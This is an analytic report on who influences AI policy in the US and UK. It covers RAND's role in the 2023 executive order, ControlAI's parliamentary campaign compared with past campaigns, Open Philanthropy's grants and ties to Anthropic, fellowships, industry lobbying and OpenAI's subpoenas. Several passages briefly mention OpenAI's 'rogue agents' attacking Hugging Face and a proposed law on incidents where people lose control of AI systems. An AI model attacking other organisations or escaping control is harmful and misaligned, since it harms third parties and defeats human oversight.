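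If the researcher looks for the phrase and doesn't find it, the probability that the think tank caused the clause should fall to about 0.10, because the think tank caused only six of the 62 clauses without the phrase. An organisation that reports only the matches it finds leaves out the results that should lower the estimate of its influence.

Both inputs are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them:

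| Prior | Evidence 2 times likelier | 4 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

A sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.1 and an admirer who starts with 0.5 can therefore still disagree about the same phrase. A second piece of evidence would bring them closer only if it is independent, so ten news articles based on one press release count as one piece of evidence.

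### RAND and the executive order

People who argue about RAND's role in Biden's 2023 order often confuse the claim that RAND shaped the text of section 4, which set out the reporting rule, with the claim that the rule wouldn't have existed without RAND.

RAND's written drafts are strong evidence that it influenced the text. The White House probably would not have received drafts on the relevant section from RAND if it had wanted no help. Senator Ted Cruz and RAND described the scale of this help differently, but both agree that RAND provided some. RAND's admission is stronger evidence than a boast would be, because RAND would rather play down its role.

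The same drafts are weak evidence of whether the rule would have existed anyway, because they are about equally likely in either case. Officials who had already decided on a reporting rule would also have wanted drafts, and they would naturally have asked Alstott and Jason Matheny, who had both worked in the Biden White House.

The timing is only weak evidence that RAND influenced the executive order. Alstott was promoting his ideas months before Biden signed it, so the timing fits, but it also fits influence by GovAI and the AI companies.

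The phrase about evading human control was missing from Alstott's testimony, though RAND could have copied it into its private drafts. The much higher threshold for reporting computing clusters is harder to explain if officials simply adopted Alstott's plan, which suggests that RAND was not the only source.

RAND therefore very likely shaped some of section 4, but it is much less likely that the reporting rule depended on RAND. A historian could learn more from the White House's own version as it stood just before RAND's drafts arrived. Any provision already in that version can't have come from RAND, unless RAND had suggested it in conversation.

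### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

Another way to judge a campaign is to compare it with others. lgonza and a co-author did this for ControlAI's work in Britain, using eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed of recruitment, and had needed fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The main figures in their table are these:

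| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | A statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5½ years | 1–2 | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | About a year | 3–5 | A referendum on leaving the EU |
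| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 | Broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | A pledge on Palestine |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | About a year | Unknown | A promise to vote with the climate in mind |
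| Results UK (1986) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Membership of cross-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 | A motion for a climate law |

The authors declared their ties to ControlAI and asked for criticism. The ties matter because several entries in the full table are the authors' own opinions. They rated ControlAI's subject as very unfamiliar, which is fair. They rated its request as a high commitment, which is debatable, since the statement asks ministers to keep a promise from Labour's manifesto. The ControlAI figures come from the group's publications and staff, and the article ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

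Only some of the campaigns are comparable. The closest matches are Zero Hour, the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, which all asked national politicians to back one measure. Greenpeace collected promises from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from councillors. Results UK's total has built up over 40 years, so an average over that period doesn't show how fast it grew at the start.

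Even among these, the ranking depends on who counts. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster, or roughly 47, were MPs. Zero Hour had 192 MPs. Their rates per month were:

- **ControlAI:** 47 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 MPs
- **Zero Hour:** 192 ÷ 66 ≈ 2.9 MPs
- **People's Pledge:** 87 ÷ 12 ≈ 7.3 MPs
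- **Big Ask:** 412 ÷ 42 ≈ 9.8 MPs

On this measure ControlAI ties for last. If peers and devolved members count, its rate rises to about 7.8 a month, second to the Big Ask. The claim that ControlAI has signed up 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians also depends on who is counted. That figure implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, but the legislatures whose members ControlAI counted have about 1,700, which would lower the share to 7.4 per cent.

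ControlAI's recruitment isn't the fastest, but it is impressive for three people who began with no contacts, when very few MPs had heard of superintelligence. Other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on their MPs.

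The comparison is much less informative about whether signatures lead to laws. lgonza and the co-author chose campaigns that were well known and relatively successful. This makes the comparison harder for ControlAI, but it leaves out campaigns that collected a hundred names and were then forgotten, so nobody can work out from the table how often that happens. Zero Hour has almost twice as many parliamentary supporters as ControlAI, but its bill stalled in the Commons in January 2025. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024.

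The signatures ControlAI has gathered have not yet produced a law. The closest thing to one is the government's promise in October 2026 to extend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to incidents where people lose control of an AI system. ControlAI's allies had tried to amend the same bill in March, which is some evidence that they helped. But they had asked for a shutdown power, not incident reports. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which would have given ministers good reason to make the promise even without ControlAI.

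### How the Big Ask became a law

Friends of the Earth started the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. It called for a law requiring the government to cut carbon emissions every year, which no country had at the time. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months into the campaign, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

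lgonza and the co-author note that signing such a motion commits an MP to very little. A majority of the Commons is still a different kind of signal from 47 MPs, who make up about 7 per cent of it. Ministers could expect a climate bill to pass easily, and they could expect trouble from constituents if they blocked it.

Party politics also helped the campaign. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to make his party look greener. In September 2006 he called for a climate bill, and Tony Blair's Labour government then risked looking less serious about the climate than the Conservatives. In October the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the Treasury arguing that ignoring climate change would cost far more than dealing with it. The government announced its bill the following month.

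Process tracing strongly supports crediting Friends of the Earth with part of the result. It had asked for a binding law before either of the main party leaders took up the idea, and one of its campaigners, Bryony Worthington, joined the civil service team that drafted the bill. The government changed the campaign's text, replacing yearly targets with five-year carbon budgets, which allow for a cold winter or a recession. Because Cameron, Stern and the letter-writers all pushed in the same direction within a few months, nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the campaign.

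Climate change was already a familiar subject in 2005, and most politicians accepted the science, so Friends of the Earth could spend its time arguing for a law. ControlAI still has to persuade many MPs that the danger exists. It also seems to lack an equivalent of Cameron, since lgonza and their co-author mention no leader of a major party who has promised to ban superintelligence.

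## Who pays for the advice, and whose interests does it serve?

Many of the groups that warn governments about catastrophic AI rely on funding from a single foundation, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Technology companies pay for most of the lobbying on AI, fund think tanks, and meet ministers far more often than their critics do. People on each side suspect that the other's advice serves its funders.

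### The largest donor

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Matsakis.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant that launched CSET. Pages such as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* record later gifts, Good Ventures being the couple's own foundation. The eleven grants in this table, to CSET, RAND and the fellowship programme that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, add up to about $151 million:

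| Recipient | Date | Amount | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Fellowship programme | January 2022 | $2.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND (biosecurity) | 2023 | $14 million | Open Philanthropy |
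| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |

The table is incomplete. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page on an unsigned reference site, lists another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The site also records a $10 million gift to RAND in September 2025 for work on evaluating AI systems.

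CSET's share is $101.9 million, slightly more than the $97 million newspapers usually report. In 2019 Open Philanthropy feared that heavy regulation of AI would be premature, and it listed the chance of CSET encouraging such regulation as a risk of the grant. A donor who wanted rules to protect an AI company would probably not have written that, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left. Matheny went to the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August.

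Matheny later became RAND's president, and he could spend all seven gifts to RAND in the table at his discretion. The donor therefore had no formal say over which studies the money paid for, but it trusted Matheny's judgement and believed he broadly shared its outlook.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several smaller grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One of them, in 2020, supported the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for the government to license advanced AI.

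### The ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Politico described the other connections in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps choose those directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

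Muehlhauser recommended the gift of $10.5 million to RAND in October 2023, when he and Matheny both held these posts. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". If so, neither man stood to profit, but both had duties to Anthropic while Muehlhauser was recommending money for Matheny to spend.

Some of these ties have since ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. In 2025 Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares worth roughly $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. Longterm Wiki describes these shares as only part of his stake, so he may still own others. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by contrast, had joined Anthropic's staff.

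Giving the shares away means Moskovitz can't profit from them personally, but the charity still benefits if Anthropic does well, because it can make more grants when the shares rise.

Anthropic's staff may soon provide more money than Moskovitz. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give away $37 billion. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though its head, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

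Coefficient also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The next wave of this funding depends on the AI companies' stock market listings, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. An investigator who found a serious fault just before a listing could reduce the wealth that pays for future investigations.

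### How outsiders pay people who work in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a non-profit or a state government, normally for up to two years, with a possible extension. The person keeps their old job, and the two employers agree on who pays.

Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited from CSET to the Biden White House, stayed on Georgetown University's payroll, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request. The federal government reimbursed the university each month for his salary and benefits, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his work there. The documents are better evidence that a small circle of people hired each other than that a donor bought a place in the White House.

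The Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. But he had discussed chips as a tool of national policy in a 2020 CSET paper, before Anthropic existed. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules, and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

In Congress, an outside organisation can pay the whole salary of a fellow who works in a member's office. The 2022 cohort of Open Philanthropy's fellowship had 15 fellows, at an average cost of about $191,000 each, including running the programme. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate. By October 2023, Horizon was running the programme, and each of the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer,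 on AI had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty placed staff in the technology department, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* found that industry groups supplied most of the people on secondment across the departments it studied.

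### What industry pays for

Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle, had given or promised the Tony Blair Institute at least £257 million by 2025, according to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports. This is more than twice the total of the grants in the table above. Oracle sells computing services to governments, and the institute advises governments to use AI more. Blair was enthusiastic about technology long before the donations, so the money may have amplified his views without changing them.

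An earlier dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, is a warning about such funding. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's research on monopolies, praised the European Commission for fining Google. Schmidt complained, and within months Lynn's team had to leave. New America's president said Lynn had been a poor colleague and denied that Google had interfered. Even if she was right, other researchers there had reason to hesitate before criticising Google.

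In Washington, 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023 represented industry, according to a count cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* describes how trade associations, consultancies and think tanks in Brussels repeated the big technology companies' message that regulation would make Europe stagnate. An official who hears this from several organisations may not realise that the same companies support many of them.

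### Counting meetings in Britain

lgonza and a co-author examined 15 months of official disclosures and found that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in AI meetings with ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

The ratio of 8.7 doesn't follow from the totals they published. They list 314 AI meetings with industry at DSIT, and 314 ÷ 28 is about 11.2. A ratio of 8.7 would require about 244 industry voices. They may have counted meetings for one figure and participants for the other, but they don't explain the discrepancy. Their ties to ControlAI also matter, because ControlAI benefits if readers believe that its opponents dominate.

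Sorting the meetings takes judgement too, because departments publish little about them. DSIT (2026) records that in October 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, met Microsoft to discuss the "UK Tech landscape" and Universal Music Group to discuss AI and copyright. The Microsoft meeting may have been mostly about AI or hardly about it at all. Universal belongs to an industry, but it often opposes AI developers on copyright.

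An independent count supports this. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025), businesses made up 2,216 of the 2,716 outside participants (82 per cent) in DSIT's meetings on all subjects between April 2023 and June 2024. Academics made up 7.5 per cent, charities and consumer groups 3.8 per cent, and think tanks 1 per cent. The business share fell to 69 per cent in Labour's first three months.

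Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since a department responsible for technology has to talk to the companies that build it. In the House of Lords, a peer complained that ministers listened too much to American technology companies. Baroness Jones replied for the government that the charge was "as unfair as it is unfounded", according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. But ministers had met five of those companies 90 times in the government's first six months.

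Industry's influence could grow further. In July 2026 the government merged DSIT into a new business department, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Businesses had made up 92 per cent of the outsiders who met the old Department for Business and Trade.

### Hidden conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects their funders have an interest in. He thought the AI industry was in effect placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, accused Open Philanthropy of using Horizon to obscure where the fellows came from.

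Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their views on long-term risks, and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had published the name and office of every fellow in the 2022 cohort. But it also said, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The same document promised ideological diversity, so it shows a preference for people interested in the subject more than a requirement that they hold particular beliefs.

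It has become harder to see who pays for Horizon. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, two of the largest gifts Horizon received in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose of "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, where a donor gives money and later recommends which charities should get it. The filing names the manager but not the donor.

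American law does little about this kind of conflict. A federal official on loan may not work on a matter in which they or their employer has a financial interest, but the rule doesn't extend to the employer's donors. The rule could have barred Buchanan from a decision about Georgetown's finances, but not from one that affected Moskovitz's shares.

Conflicts of interest on the industry side can be just as hard to see. Matt Clifford, who advised Keir Starmer on AI, had investments in nearly 500 technology companies, most of them through a firm he had co-founded. The technology department knew about the investments but refused to publish the full list, which Democracy for Sale obtained through a freedom of information request.

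### Rules that favour large firms

Deborah Raji warned that licences would entrench a few rich companies. She aimed the warning partly at experts funded by Open Philanthropy, who she feared would promote licences. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the rich companies but not smaller ones.

Both can be right, depending on where the law draws the line. Suppose a law costs every company it covers $5 million a year:

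- **Revenue of $50 billion:** 0.01 per cent of revenue
- **Revenue of $500 million:** 1 per cent of revenue
- **Revenue below the threshold:** nothing

Rules that apply only above a size threshold are hardest on companies that have just crossed it, because smaller companies are exempt and the largest barely notice the burden. California's threshold of $500 million in revenue protects start-ups, but it could still help the leading companies against their nearest challengers.

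The companies' behaviour mostly contradicts the idea that they wanted strict rules as protection. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped fund a political committee that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits Raji's suspicion better, because that law required other developers to do what Anthropic was already doing. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may favour such laws for this reason. But the law also stops Anthropic from quietly lowering its own standards, which is the reason Anthropic gave for supporting it.

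### Present harms and the distraction argument

Raji also worried that talk of extinction would lead legislators to neglect bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress seldom returns to a technology once it has dealt with it, so advocates may get only "one shot". RAND's spokesman replied that researchers can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once.

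Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in a 2025 paper. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits, and were then asked how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

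The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one danger at a time. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, because committees have limited time and a hearing on one danger can displace a hearing on another. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading some headlines, not the effect of years of coverage.

Attention to extinction probably didn't keep present harms off the agenda, but it may have affected which duties were strictest once officials began writing the details. Biden's 2023 order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and the EU's AI Act also covers both kinds of harm. But the chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice made assessing catastrophic risks compulsory and gave companies more discretion over discrimination.

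### Is AI policy already captured?

Wei and colleagues say that regulatory capture has occurred only if a policy harms the public interest and industry's influence brought it about. Lobbying that produces a good law therefore doesn't count as capture.

In January and February 2024, Wei and fellow researchers interviewed experts on AI policy in 17 sessions. They included current and former congressional staff, academics, people at American and European think tanks, and grantmakers at a foundation. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed each of them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

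The experts most often mentioned these four:

- **Agenda-setting** (15 of 17 interviews): companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal.
- **Advocacy** (13): companies and trade associations lobby officials and legislators directly.
- **Academic capture** (10): companies pay for research, and the researchers then advise governments.
- **Information management** (9): companies know more than officials do about their own models and choose what to reveal.

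Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. The interviews took place before Trump's return to office and the AI companies' election spending, so the same people might answer differently now. Seventeen interviews can show which mechanisms informed people notice, but not how often those mechanisms work.

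The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a more recent study, which also found that influencing the debate was among the most common methods companies used. The study's main example is the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

Wei and colleagues limit their definition to industry, so a foundation can't capture a policy on its own. But it can use many of the same methods:

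| Mechanism | A company | A foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Says that rules will slow innovation | Pays for far more research on catastrophe than on bias |
| Advocacy | Hires lobbyists | Gives money to groups that lobby |
| Academic capture | Funds a university laboratory | Launches a research centre such as CSET |
| Information management | Keeps worrying test results secret | Has few secrets about models to keep |
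| Revolving door | Hires a legislator's chief of staff | Pays fellows who later take government jobs |
| Relationship networks | Executives socialise with officials | Grantmakers and officials are former colleagues |

Donor-funded groups and AI companies are most alike in academic capture. A centre that gets nearly all its money from one donor can tell what interests that donor without being told. The two differ most in information management, because officials can find another expert on AI risk but usually can't find another source for a company's unpublished tests.

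Companies and foundations also have different motives. A company's directors are expected to make money, while a foundation can support rules that would cost its donor money. The foundation is therefore less likely to be acting out of self-interest, but its views may still be wrong, and voters can't remove its staff if they are.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put legal pressure on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profit organisations, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional business.

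Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had co-sponsored California's SB 53, and OpenAI wanted the group's private communications about the bill, including those with legislators. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He also said his group then had trouble getting insurance.

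Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and several groups had begun opposing the restructuring soon after Musk sued. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. His colleague Joshua Achiam wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

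Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode about its donors and its contacts with Musk, but it explains much less well why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. Many groups also had their own reasons to object to the restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that more than 60, including civil rights and labour organisations, joined a coalition to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Whatever OpenAI intended, a company with a large legal department can demand documents with little effort, but responding can take a small charity weeks.

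### What the remedies would cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Congress could require each office to publish the names of its fellows and the original source of their pay, and British departments could publish advisers' financial interests and more detail about ministers' meetings. An official British review has asked whether consultant lobbyists should have to register contacts with special advisers and less senior officials, according to Spotlight on Corruption (2026). That change would still not cover the companies' own lobbyists, because the register excludes them.

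The main drawback would be for donors who want privacy. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their largest donors, because the rule might deter people from giving. The subpoenas suggest this concern has some basis, since a company could use a list of donors to put pressure on its critics' supporters. A rule that covered only people working inside government would avoid most of this problem.

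Mixed funding would be much harder to arrange. If CSET had limited Open Philanthropy to a quarter of the $101.9 million it received, it would have had to find about $76 million elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation, an older American donor, gave CSET $3 million in 2022, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*, and lists another $275,000 in 2024. Few other foundations have shown much interest in AI risk, and a think tank that turned to technology companies for the rest would exchange one conflict of interest for another. Having more donors wouldn't provide much independence either if they all got rich from Anthropic shares.

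Ministers could make access fairer without holding many more meetings. *Levelling the playing field* (Havenhand and Hawley, 2025) recommends that the government work towards an "equitable access policy". DSIT's ministers could have reached a ratio of four industry meetings to every one with other people by keeping all 314 industry meetings and adding about 50 with other people. Over 15 months, that is less than one extra meeting a week.

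Expertise inside government would do most to reduce the need for outside advice. Zwetsloot himself told Politico that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Grantable lists a Horizon fellow's pay as $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care. At that rate, 100 specialists would cost Congress:

100 × ($113,000 + $15,000) = $12.8 million a year

Offices, pensions and computing power would add to the cost. Congress once had its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year when Republicans closed it in 1995 to save money.

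Keeping the specialists may be harder than hiring them. Berger told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes had struggled to retain staff, and AI companies can pay several times as much as Congress. Doubling the salaries would bring the total to about $24 million a year, less than Coefficient gave Redwood Research in a single grant.
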